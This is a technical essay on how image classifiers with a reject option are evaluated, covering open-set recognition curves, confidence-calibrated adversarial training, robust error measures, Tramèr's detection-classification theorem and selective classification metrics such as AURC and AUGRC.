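With so many ties, it matters whether an image's confidence must reach the threshold or exceed it. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) requires confidence above the threshold for both rates. At a threshold of 1, that rejects every image tied at 1, while "at least 1" accepts them all. The 2018 paper printed "at least" for unknown images and "above" for known ones. Read literally, at a threshold of 1 this counts every tied unknown image as a false positive and no tied known image as correct.

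### What the area leaves out

Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it. Ignoring ties, the area equals the chance that the classifier labels a random known image correctly and also gives it more confidence than a random unknown image. In the worked example, this happens in 65 of the 100 pairs of known and unknown images, so the area is 65%. The area cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is 80% here.

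Another model could have the same area of 65% with an accuracy of 0% at a false positive rate of 0%, 20% at 10%, 70% at 20%, and 80% from 30% onwards. It would be less accurate than the first model at strict thresholds but more accurate at loose ones. False positive rates above 10% take up nine tenths of the horizontal axis, so the area is a poor measure of accuracy at strict thresholds, which operators often need.

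Rabinowitz and colleagues report the area under the curve but warn that it combines all thresholds, "which is not how systems operate". Bisgin and colleagues refuse to compute it, partly because curves that stop early cover different ranges. They also complain that many papers report a single "OSCR" number without explaining the calculation.

AUROC, the area under a different curve, is even less suitable. It is the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, whether or not the classifier labels the known image correctly. Bisgin and colleagues trained a network on 116 dog breeds and tested it with objects, vehicles and food as unknowns. Using the network's largest raw score as its confidence gave an AUROC of 97.9%, against 95.4% for OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, which lowers confidence for images far from a class's typical examples. But at a false positive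 rate of 1%, OpenMax had a thresholded accuracy of 58.6% and the raw score only 49.6%. At a rate of 10%, the two accuracies were nearly equal.

### Large and small classes

Palechor and colleagues point out that the correct classification rate is biased when some known classes have more test images than others. If a classifier accepts and correctly labels 95% of 900 cat pictures but only 35% of 100 fox pictures, its rate is 89%, while the average over the two classes is 65%. Their test had 50 images per class, which removes this bias. Even then, a classifier could get every image in one class right and every image in another wrong without the curve showing it.

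Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore keep one threshold for all classes, calculate thresholded accuracy for each class, and report how much it varies. On ImageNet, they found large differences between classes as the threshold rose, similar to what Jones and colleagues found for selective accuracy in subgroups. A stricter threshold may thus leave a classifier almost unable to recognise some classes while its overall accuracy still looks acceptable.

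### Practice in 2026

The area under the curve remains popular. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, use it as their main measure for birds, aircraft and cars, where the known and unknown classes can be very similar. They trained each model three times from different random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation. They average the curves over the runs at each false positive rate. Averaging at each threshold would be worse, because the same threshold can give different false positive rates in different runs.

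The method adjusts label smoothing for each training image, with more smoothing for images whose class already stands out clearly. The headline gain of 4.7% is relative. The area under the curve rose from 64.5% to 67.5%, or three percentage points, with standard deviations of about 0.8. The improvement is probably real, but it is the best of 96 comparisons, so the true gain may well be smaller. In another test, the area rose from 66.9% to 69.3%, but the original method's standard deviation was 2.3 points, a spread that a single run of each model would not have revealed. With three runs each, luck in training could easily explain the gain in that test.

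van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, report the area together with a measure called operational open-set accuracy, which gives known and unknown images equal weight at one chosen threshold. Bahavan and colleagues reject this measure because choosing the threshold requires a separate set of unknown images, often from another dataset, which may not resemble the unknowns in the test. That is a fair criticism of it as a way to rank methods. But anyone who runs a classifier has to choose a threshold before seeing the unknowns it will meet, and an area cannot show how badly that choice might go.

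van den Bergh and colleagues also found that results on small datasets do not predict results on ImageNet when training uses known unknowns. Objectosphere, which did so well on digits, can fall below a plain network there. When the known unknowns look like some of the known classes, pushing down the response to one also pushes down the response to the other. A simple extra class worked better in their tests. Bisgin and colleagues had found an extra class inferior to a method closely related to Objectosphere on the same ImageNet classes, though they noted that their training gave the unknown images less weight in the version with the extra class.

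### Found images and optimised images

The unknown images in these experiments all come from existing collections, and the unlisted diseases come from a simulator. Nobody altered them to raise the classifier's confidence, whereas the attacker in a fooling test changes an image thousands of times to do so. A false positive rate of 1% means that the classifier accepts one in 100 images from a particular collection, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could find other images that the classifier would accept.

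Dhamija and colleagues' plain digit network had an accuracy of 92.9% when it accepted 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Spigler's plain digit network, on a similar task, had an accuracy of 99% at its 99% threshold, but the attack succeeded in 99% of trials. The networks and thresholds differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results show that Spigler would have learned little about fooling from a good curve on photographs.

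A researcher could also plot thresholded accuracy against the fooling rate. However, each curve would apply only to one attack with one step cap, just as an open-set curve applies only to one set of unknown images.

Rescaling confidence also matters more under attack. It cannot change how a fixed set of images is ranked, but it can make scores so small that an attack on them has no usable gradient. Something similar may explain why Spigler's adaptive attack never fooled COOL. The classifier would be no safer against someone who attacked the original score.

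## Confidence-calibrated adversarial training: a threshold set on clean inputs, and what rejection costs

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) gave each model its own threshold, chosen so that the model accepted at least 99% of the clean inputs it classified correctly. They then attacked the models and counted the wrong answers that passed the threshold. Most of their attacks make small changes to real pictures, and the altered pictures still have a correct label. Later researchers therefore asked whether a classifier should get full credit for rejecting such a picture.

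### Training for low confidence

Adversarial training attacks a network while it learns and trains it on the altered pictures. In the usual version, the attack searches for the change that most increases the network's error while altering each pixel by at most ε. The network then learns to give the altered picture its original label with high confidence. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Stutz and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.03 for colour photographs.

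They thought the high confidence was a mistake, because nothing lowers it outside the range of changes used in training. With ordinary adversarial training, their digit network gave wrong answers that were accepted for 1.7% of test digits when the attack could change pixels by up to 0.3, and for 100% when it could change them by up to 0.4.

Their alternative teaches the network to become less confident as a picture changes. With K classes, and d for the largest change to any pixel, the target output for an altered picture is

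target = λ × (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (1/K on every class)

λ = (1 − d/ε)^10

A clean picture has d = 0, so its target is full confidence in the correct class. At d = ε, the target is the same for every class, which is 10% each if there are ten. The exponent makes the correct class's target fall steeply, in this case to 41% at d = 0.1ε and 10.1% at d = 0.5ε.

Half the images in each training batch are clean, so the network still learns to label clean images. For the other half, the attack maximises confidence in any wrong class, since the classifier rejects wrong answers below the threshold.

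Confidence-calibrated training reduces ordinary accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. If two pictures from different classes lie within ε of each other, ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give the same altered picture two different labels with high confidence, while the calibrated version trains it to have low confidence there. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was 89.9% for the calibrated network, 83.4% for ordinary adversarial training with the same mix of clean and altered pictures, and 91.7% for a plain network.

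### A separate threshold for each model

Stutz and colleagues set aside 1,000 test images and, for each model, picked a threshold that at least 99% of the correctly classified images passed. On MNIST, the threshold was 0.98 for the plain network, 0.85 for the calibrated one, and 1.00 after rounding for the one with ordinary adversarial training. A shared threshold of 0.99 would probably have rejected many more correct answers from the calibrated network than from the others.

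The rule also defeats Spigler's trivial defence of multiplying every confidence by 0.89, because the threshold would fall by the same factor and the classifier would still accept the same inputs.

The rule makes each model lose the same share of its correct answers, so a model with higher ordinary accuracy still keeps more of them. Thresholded accuracy is roughly 99% of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, thresholded accuracy is about 89.0% for the calibrated network and 82.6% for ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, the two figures are about 96.1% and 95.6%, so the comparison there is on nearly equal terms.

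The threshold depends on about ten images, because 1% of 1,000 is ten. By chance alone, a threshold chosen this way could reject between about 0.5% and 1.7% of correct answers on new images.

### What the robust error counts

For each test image, Stutz and colleagues kept the clean version and the altered version with the highest confidence in a wrong class. Their measure at threshold t is

robust error(t) = (images with a wrong answer accepted on either version) / (images with any answer accepted on either version)

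The denominator excludes every image for which the classifier rejects both versions. Like selective accuracy, this error rate can therefore look good for a classifier that accepts very few inputs.

For example, a classifier might label 970 of 1,000 clean images correctly. At its threshold, it accepts 961 of those correct answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. If an attack then produces accepted wrong answers for 300 of the 961 images and for none of the images the classifier had rejected, the robust error is 320/981, or 32.6%.

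Suppose a stricter classifier accepts only 100 clean images, all correctly, and the attack fools it on ten of them. It rejects the other 900 images, both clean and attacked. Its robust error is 10/100, or 10%, even though it gives no label for 90% of the images. The 99% rule would not allow such a strict threshold if the classifier could label most images correctly without one. The formula needs that rule, and a robust error is hard to interpret without the clean acceptance rate.

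Robust error includes mistakes on clean images as well as successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, it was 62.7% for standard adversarial training, of which 47.6 percentage points came from successful attacks on images the network otherwise got right. For the calibrated network, the figures were 68.4% and 59.9 points, so it did worse on both measures against the kind of attack used in training.

### One attack run or 84

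The calibrated network did better on SVHN. Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with seven methods and 84 restarts in total, and counted the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeded.

| Robust error on SVHN | Calibrated network | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest single run | 23.6% | 52.1% |
| Second strongest run | 13.7% | 52.0% |
| All runs together | 39.1% | 56.0% |

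The calibrated network's error was less than half that of the network with ordinary adversarial training when measured with only the strongest attack run, but about 70% as high when measured with all the runs. Different runs against the ordinary network succeeded on mostly the same images, so a single run was enough to reveal nearly all of its errors. The weaker runs mattered more for the calibrated network, where together they succeeded on about 150 images that the strongest run had missed.

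Adding runs can raise this count but never lower it, unlike a fooling rate over separate trials. If each of the 84 runs had fooled a random 10% of the images, the runs together would have fooled almost all of them. The actual total was 39.1%, which means that the runs fooled many of the same images even on the calibrated network. Another run or a different attack might still have fooled additional images.

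The number of steps in each run mattered too. These are the errors from a single run that started at the unaltered image:

| Steps | Calibrated network | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| 2,000 | 23.3% | 50.1% |

The calibrated network looks nine times as robust at 200 steps but only about twice as robust at 1,000. Its error hardly changes between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but the other runs raised the total to 39.1%, so the attack had not found every error by then.

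The starting point also made a large difference. From a random start, 2,000 steps gave an error of only 5.2% on the calibrated network. Backtracking, in which the attack keeps a step only if it raises confidence in a wrong class and otherwise tries smaller steps, mattered a lot too. Without it, a run using about as much computation as 200 steps with backtracking reached 2.6%, barely above the network's 2.1% error on clean images.

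An attack also has to make the wrong answer confident enough to pass the threshold. The usual attack lowers confidence in the correct class without trying to raise it in any particular wrong class. On MNIST it changed the calibrated network's answer for every digit, but almost none of the wrong answers passed the threshold, and robust error was 0.2%. An adaptive attack that maximised confidence in a wrong class increased robust error to 7.1%.

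### Optimised noise images

Stutz and colleagues also ran a test similar to the fooling experiments. They started from random noise and altered it to raise the network's confidence in some class. They call the resulting images distal adversarial examples because the images are far from any real picture.

| Share of noise images accepted | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
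| Ordinary adversarial training | 100% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Calibrated network | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three networks accepted about 99% of their correct answers on clean images at these thresholds. The calibrated network's 0% therefore can't come from a threshold that also rejects most real pictures, which was a possible explanation for the low fooling rate in *Fitted Learning*.

However, on SVHN and CIFAR-10 the search could move each pixel by at most 0.03 from its random starting value, so the result was still noise, whereas Spigler's generator could produce any image. The zeros show that the network has low confidence on and around random noise, but a wider search might find fooling images elsewhere.

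### Accepting fewer clean images

Stutz and colleagues repeated the tests with stricter thresholds, which accepted 98% and 95% of correct answers. They concluded that robustness improved too little to justify the extra rejections. This conclusion fits the results for the main SVHN attack, where the calibrated network's robust error fell from 39.1% to 37.6% and then 36.5%.

It fits some of their other results less well. When the attack could change SVHN pixels by 0.06, robust error fell from 53.1% to 44.1% at 98% acceptance. On MNIST, robust error under an attack limited to changing 15 pixels was 14.8% at 99% acceptance and 2.2% at 95%. Some operators would willingly reject another four correct answers in 100 for that reduction in error.

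Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020) accepted a much larger loss of clean inputs in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, where they set their threshold to reject 10% of them. Their system takes the internal values from several layers of a network, uses them to score each class, and rejects an input if the highest score is too low.

The 10% is a share of all clean inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% of Stutz and colleagues. If a classifier is wrong about 8% of photographs, most of the photographs it rejects could be mistakes. But a classifier that gets 99% of handwritten digits right makes only one mistake per 100 digits, so at least nine of the ten it rejects must have been classified correctly.

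Sotgiu and colleagues also count a rejection as an error on clean inputs but as correct once the attacker may change the input at all. Suppose a classifier accepts and correctly labels 90% of clean inputs and rejects the rest. Its accuracy is 90% with no attack and 100% under an attack too small to affect any decision.

Sotgiu and colleagues give readers some protection against this. They report rejection rates next to accuracy under attack, and subtracting the rejection rate from the accuracy gives the share of altered inputs that the system still labels correctly. They also plot accuracy under attack against the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected, so a reader who finds 10% too high can look up the accuracy at a lower rate.

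### Requiring a correct answer on the clean input

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter measure, which counts a test input as a success only if two conditions hold:

- The classifier accepts the clean version and labels it correctly.
- For every altered version within distance ε, the classifier either rejects it or labels it correctly.

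The denominator is the whole test set. A classifier that rejects everything scores 0%, because it fails the first condition on every input. The score cannot exceed thresholded accuracy, since every success requires a correct, accepted answer on a clean input.

In the example with 1,000 images, the first classifier accepts 961 correct answers and the attack defeats 300 of them, so it scores 66.1%. The stricter classifier scores 9%, even though its robust error was only 10%, so readers can see the problem without a separate rule about clean acceptance. But they can't tell from a single score why a classifier fails, because one that no attack ever fools but that rejects a third of clean inputs could also score 66.1%.

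### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr proved that rejecting an altered picture is closer in difficulty to working out its original label than it seems. If a classifier with a reject option succeeds on an input x at distance ε, one can use it to build a classifier without a reject option that labels x correctly at distance ε/2.

Let z be the altered input. The new classifier works in two steps:

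1. Run the original classifier on z. If it accepts z, return its answer.
2. If it rejects z, search every input within ε/2 of z for one that the original classifier accepts, and return the answer for that input.

The attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z, so any input within ε/2 of z is within ε of x. The original classifier either rejects such an input or labels it correctly, so the search cannot return a wrong label. The search also always finds an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the original classifier accepts it. This last step requires the condition on the clean input.

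Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier is far too slow to use, since nobody knows a practical way to search every picture within a given distance when the classifier is a deep network. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. If so, a slow classifier far more robust than any existing one would be a major discovery too. The theorem doesn't prove that part of the argument, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing power would help.

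He also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This lowers accuracy on clean inputs, because the detector also rejects those too close to a boundary between classes.

### Twelve of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He calculated the robust accuracy that each detector's published results implied at distance ε and compared it with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed in 2022. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best real classifier reached 30%.

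Tramèr thought weak testing was the most likely explanation. Most of the papers had tried only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. His comparison can't prove that any particular claim is false, but Stutz and colleagues also tested one of the 12, the Mahalanobis detector, which checks how far a network's internal values lie from typical ones. Its published results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% robust accuracy for pixel changes of up to 20/255. Stutz and colleagues attacked it with changes less than half that size and measured a robust error of 94.1%.

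The calibrated network was not among the 14, but the same check works on it. On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues reported a robust error of 0.3% for changes of up to 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Allowing for rejected clean digits, that is about 98% or 99% on Tramèr's measure, which implies that an equally accurate classifier exists for changes of up to 1.5. At that distance, the best of their comparison networks labelled about 91.5% of digits correctly without a threshold. Better classifiers for this kind of change may have existed, so the gap is only a reason to try stronger attacks.

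### Stronger attacks in 2023

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retrained the calibrated network and tested it against the original attack and a new one, which targets each wrong class in turn and tries three step sizes. The table gives robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Original attack | New attack |
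|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Results on SVHN had already suggested that the original attack was weak. Doubling the permitted change from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Sotgiu and colleagues had warned about results like this, because an attacker who may change a picture enough can turn it into a picture of something else, so accuracy should eventually fall to zero. If accuracy barely moves, the attack has probably failed to find effective changes.

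Each run of the new attack took 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the original. But across nine wrong classes, three step sizes and several starting points, the new attack took about 30,000 steps per image, while the original took about 11,000.

The new results also changed the comparison with ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues had found a robust error of 39.1% for the calibrated network and 56.0% for the ordinary adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 45.3% and 46.1% respectively, a difference too small to be meaningful with 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training did clearly better, with 50.0% against 27.7%. The calibrated network kept a large lead only on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4, where ordinary adversarial training scored 0%.

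Some of the shift on SVHN may come from the setup. Chen and colleagues let each model reject 5% of correct answers on SVHN and CIFAR-10 instead of 1%, and they trained each network only once. They were also promoting their own method. The gap between the two attacks on the calibrated network doesn't depend on these choices, and it shows that the robustness figures from 2020 were too optimistic.

### Charging for rejections

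Even the lower scores give full credit for rejecting any altered picture, however slight the change. By that standard, the calibrated network did well on MNIST, with a robust accuracy of 75.50% for changes of up to 0.4. It rejected 1.82% of clean digits and got 99.90% of the accepted ones right. But Chen and colleagues found that for 99.30% of test digits, the network would reject some version with no pixel changed by more than 0.02. That is about five of the 255 steps between black and white, which few people would notice.

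This behaviour is expected given the training targets. With ε = 0.3, the target confidence for a digit altered by 0.02 is about 0.55, well below the MNIST threshold of 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues reported. The target drops below 0.85 at a change of about 0.005, slightly more than one grey level.

Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a robustness curve. Let ε be the largest change the attacker may make, and let α be a number from 0 to 1. Then

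R(α) = share of test inputs for which the classifier accepts no wrong answer within ε and rejects no version within αε

At α = 0 only the clean version has to be accepted, so R(0) is Tramèr's measure. At α = 1 the classifier has to accept every altered version and label it correctly. For values in between, a rejection counts as an error unless the change is larger than αε.

With ε = 0.4 on MNIST, the curve for the calibrated network drops sharply almost at once. The last column covers a method from Chen and colleagues that searches around each input and rejects it if a small change would alter the answer.

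| Largest change that the classifier must not reject | Calibrated network | Ordinary adversarial training | Rejection by consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5% | 0% | 90.4% |
| 0.004 | 74.8% | 0% | 90.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 0% | 90.3% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |

With ε = 0.3, the calibrated network falls from 83.2% to 7.4% when it is not allowed to reject changes of up to 0.015, while ordinary adversarial training stays at about 91.5%. Stutz and colleagues' method gets nearly all its protection from rejecting altered digits, whereas ordinary adversarial training gets most of its from labelling them correctly.

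An operator who can assign a loss to each rejection can reduce the curve to one number, the average loss. Chen and colleagues set the loss for rejecting an input with a change of size r to (1 − r/ε)^p, which falls from 1, the same as for a wrong answer, to 0 as r grows to ε. A larger p makes it fall faster. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 and p = 4, rejection by consistency has an average loss of 0.059 and ordinary adversarial training with a threshold has 0.087. With p = 1, the losses are 0.295 and 0.117. The consistency method does worse at p = 1 because it rejects many inputs with larger changes, and those rejections then add more to the loss.

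### When a rejection should count as success

Whether a rejected input counts as a failed attack depends partly on what the attacker wants. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount has failed if the machine passes it to a clerk, but someone who wants to overload the clerks has succeeded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in. An attacker who can cause that with an invisible change can disrupt the car without making it misread the sign.

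The size of the change matters because a person can usually still label a slightly altered picture easily. On MNIST, networks given ordinary adversarial training can label most such digits correctly too, so rejecting nearly all of them is an avoidable failure. The case against rejection is weaker on CIFAR-10, where none of the networks that Chen and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy above 60%, even with rejections allowed, so a rejection may often be the best available result. A large change can hide what the picture showed, and then rejecting the picture is reasonable on any dataset.

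Stutz and colleagues also tested their network on CIFAR-10 photographs altered not by an attacker but by noise of the kind a camera might produce. For some types of noise, the network rejected every photograph, and they recorded an error of 0%. They presented this as a strength, but the network's thresholded accuracy on those photographs was also 0%, the same as for the classifier that accepts nothing. An ordinary user might submit pictures like these and have them all rejected.

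Fooling images need no such allowance for size, because rejecting one is always right, whether the search changed its pixels by 0.02 or 0.9. The only drawback of a defence that rejects them is that it may also reject real inputs, including noisy ones.

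## Selective classification in 2025 and 2026: the ranking depends on how much is accepted

Stutz and colleagues set each threshold so that a model accepted 99% of its correct answers on clean images. Research on selective classification more often fixes coverage, the share of all inputs accepted. For example, the evaluator accepts the half of the test inputs on which the model is most confident, then measures selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Repeating this at every level of coverage gives the accuracy-coverage curve.

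As with the open-set curve, rescaling the confidences does not change this curve. But the evaluator still has to choose which coverage to report, and that choice can determine which method looks better.

Rabanser and Papernot compare each curve with the best one possible. A perfect ranking would put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. For a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of *a*, selective accuracy would then be 100% up to a coverage of *a*, and *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. They call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap.

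### Five scores for one network

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and tested five ways of scoring its confidence. The network labelled 9,292 of the 10,000 test images correctly, leaving 708 errors to detect.

The first score was the largest softmax output. The second was entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The third, the distance score, measured how far the network's internal values for an image were from the average for its predicted class. Gogulapati also used logistic regression to estimate the chance of an error from the softmax and entropy scores together, and from all three scores. The softmax-entropy combination did almost exactly as well as entropy alone, so it is not in the table.

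| Images accepted | Errors: softmax | Errors: entropy | Errors: distance | Errors: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

Entropy and the three-signal score look equally good at 90% coverage, but at 50% coverage the three-signal score lets through more than four times as many errors as entropy. A report that gave only the 90% row would suggest that adding distance did no harm.

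All the scores rank the same answers from the same network, so the differences come only from the ranking. Gogulapati suggests, but hasn't tested, the explanation that distance disturbs the order of the most confident answers, whose softmax outputs are nearly identical. At 90% coverage the classifier accepts nearly all of those answers, so their order hardly matters.

When Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times, the three-signal score still ranked errors clearly worse overall, so the choice of images doesn't explain the difference. But with only one training run, we can't tell whether another network would show the same pattern.

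### The same counts as two accuracies

The next table converts the counts for entropy and the three-signal score into selective accuracy (out of the accepted images) and thresholded accuracy (out of all 10,000).

| Coverage | Selective: entropy | Selective: all three | Thresholded: entropy | Thresholded: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.84% | 99.32% | 49.92% | 49.66% |
| 70% | 99.39% | 98.41% | 69.57% | 68.89% |
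| 80% | 98.78% | 97.86% | 79.02% | 78.29% |
| 90% | 96.88% | 96.82% | 87.19% | 87.14% |

Within a row, both scores accept the same number of images, so the score that is better on one measure is also better on the other. At 50% coverage, the difference looks small on both measures, because the 26 extra errors amount to only 0.52 points of selective accuracy or 0.26 points of thresholded accuracy. The difference is clearer in the error rates, which are 0.16% and 0.68%.

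When coverage rises from 50% to 90%, entropy's selective accuracy falls by about three points, while its thresholded accuracy rises by 37. Entropy rejects 4,300 correct answers at 50% coverage and 573 at 90%.

At 90% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept no errors, because the network has more than 9,000 correct answers. Both scores are also far from that ranking, with selective classification gaps of 3.12 and 3.18 points.

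### Fixing the error rate instead

Many operators care more about the error rate than about coverage. Gogulapati also chose thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, using 1,000 labelled images that were not in the test set. These are the results on the test images:

| Score | Accepted | Errors | Selective accuracy | Thresholded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8,482 | 174 | 97.95% | 83.08% |
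| All three | 8,061 | 178 | 97.79% | 78.83% |
| Distance | 6,196 | 102 | 98.35% | 60.94% |

Distance has the best selective accuracy here and by far the worst thresholded accuracy. Because it ranks errors poorly, meeting the target required a much stricter threshold, which rejected thousands of correct answers. When methods differ in coverage, the two accuracies can rank them in opposite orders.

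The observed error rates are well below 5% because a threshold qualifies only if an upper bound on its true error rate is below the target. These bounds must hold simultaneously, with 95% confidence, for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled images. Even a threshold that lets through no errors must accept at least 171 of the labelled images to qualify.

With only 250 labelled images, entropy had a qualifying threshold that accepted 178 of them without an error and gave 70.84% coverage on the test set. Neither distance nor the three-signal score had a qualifying threshold, so both accepted nothing. At a target of 10%, with all 1,000 labelled images, entropy and the three-signal score had almost the same coverage, 93.97% and 93.75%. That target was easy to meet because the network's error rate was only 7.08% when it answered everything.

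### How summary areas weight errors

Summarizing the whole curve in one number avoids choosing a coverage, but different summaries weight the curve differently. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is the average selective accuracy over all coverages. Subtracting it from 1 gives AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate among accepted answers.

In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed a different area, AUGRC, which averages their generalized risk over all coverages. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and misclassified. Averaging thresholded accuracy instead gives 0.5 − AUGRC, so both averages rank methods in the same order.

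Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 answers, ranked from most to least confident. A wrong answer at rank 100 is in every accepted set of 100 or more. AURC divides it by the size of each set, so it counts heavily in the small ones. AUGRC always divides by 10,000. The table shows the weight of one wrong answer in each area, in units of 1/10,000:

| Rank of the wrong answer | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
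|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because a single very confident error can dominate it. Someone who plans to accept only the most confident 1% of answers might want that emphasis, but at 80% coverage an error counts the same whether it ranks first or five-thousandth.

AUROC, in this setting, is the chance that a random correct answer has more confidence than a random wrong one. With a for ordinary accuracy, Traub and colleagues give its relation to AUGRC:

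AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

For a single classifier, a is fixed, so AUROC and AUGRC always rank confidence scores in the same order. By this formula, Gogulapati's results give an AUGRC of about 0.76% for entropy and 1.03% for the three-signal score.

Entropy does better than the three-signal score on all three measures, but the margin varies. The three-signal score is 58% worse by AURC and 36% worse by AUGRC, but at 90% coverage it accepts only 2% more errors.

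AURC can also rank two confidence scores in the opposite order from AUROC and AUGRC. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, two of them wrong. Ordered from most to least confident, the errors are first and tenth under score A, and fourth and sixth under score B. A has the better AUROC, 50% against 43.75%, and so the better AUGRC. But B has the better average selective accuracy, 82.6% against 69.7%, and so the better AURC. If the classifier accepts three answers, it accepts one error with A and none with B. If it accepts nine, it accepts one error with A and two with B.

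Rabanser and Papernot note that, when different classifiers are compared, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve favours models that are accurate when they answer everything. A 95% accurate classifier whose confidences are random has an area of 95%. One that is 60% accurate but ranks its answers perfectly has an area of only 90.6%, even though it makes no errors at any coverage up to 60%. AUROC ranks the less accurate classifier higher, by 100% to 50%, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. AUGRC, for which lower is better, ranks the more accurate one higher, at 2.5% against 8%.

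### Selective classification under attack

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) applied these measures to attacked images. They also proposed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which is meant to keep confidence reliable under attack.

An EV-AT network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_j for each class instead of an ordinary raw score. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. Its average gives the probabilities used for classification:

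p_j = (e_j + 1) / Σ (e_k + 1)

With three classes and evidence of 97, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With no evidence, each probability is one third. The method accepts an answer if the entropy of these probabilities is at or below a threshold.

During training, an attack searches for a small change to the picture that shifts the network's evidence as much as possible. The network learns to label clean pictures correctly and to keep its evidence similar on the attacked versions. This attack therefore targets the quantities behind the acceptance score. But when Sournac and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary attack on the label, the average AUGRC over clean and attacked images improved slightly, from 6.67% to 6.38%, and average accuracy fell by only 0.25 points.

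The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, and usually allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The main test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Other tests used PGD with 20 or 100 steps, each of which changes the image in the direction that increases the network's error. Each model was trained three times.

EV-AT had an average accuracy of 71.84% and an average AUGRC of 6.52% on CIFAR-10, across clean and attacked images and four ways of varying the training pictures. TRADES-AWP, the strongest earlier method by these averages, had 70.29% and 7.68%.

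The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100. With the larger of two networks, another earlier method, IKL-AT, had a better AUGRC under AutoAttack for three of the four ways of varying the images. With the simplest of them, IKL-AT also had a better average over clean and attacked images, 17.52% against 18.02%.

### A threshold set on attacked images

Sournac and colleagues define both risk and coverage on attacked images. They aim to minimise the error rate among accepted attacked images while keeping the share accepted above a chosen level.

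They also report coverage at a 5% error rate. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with one type of data augmentation, coverage was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT, and higher than both for EV-AT. At 26% coverage, TRADES-AWP accepts and correctly classifies about 24.7% of attacked images, less than half of the 52.4% it classifies correctly without a threshold.

This threshold is set on the attacked images, whereas Stutz and colleagues set theirs on clean ones. An operator usually doesn't know which inputs are attacked and has to use one threshold for all of them.

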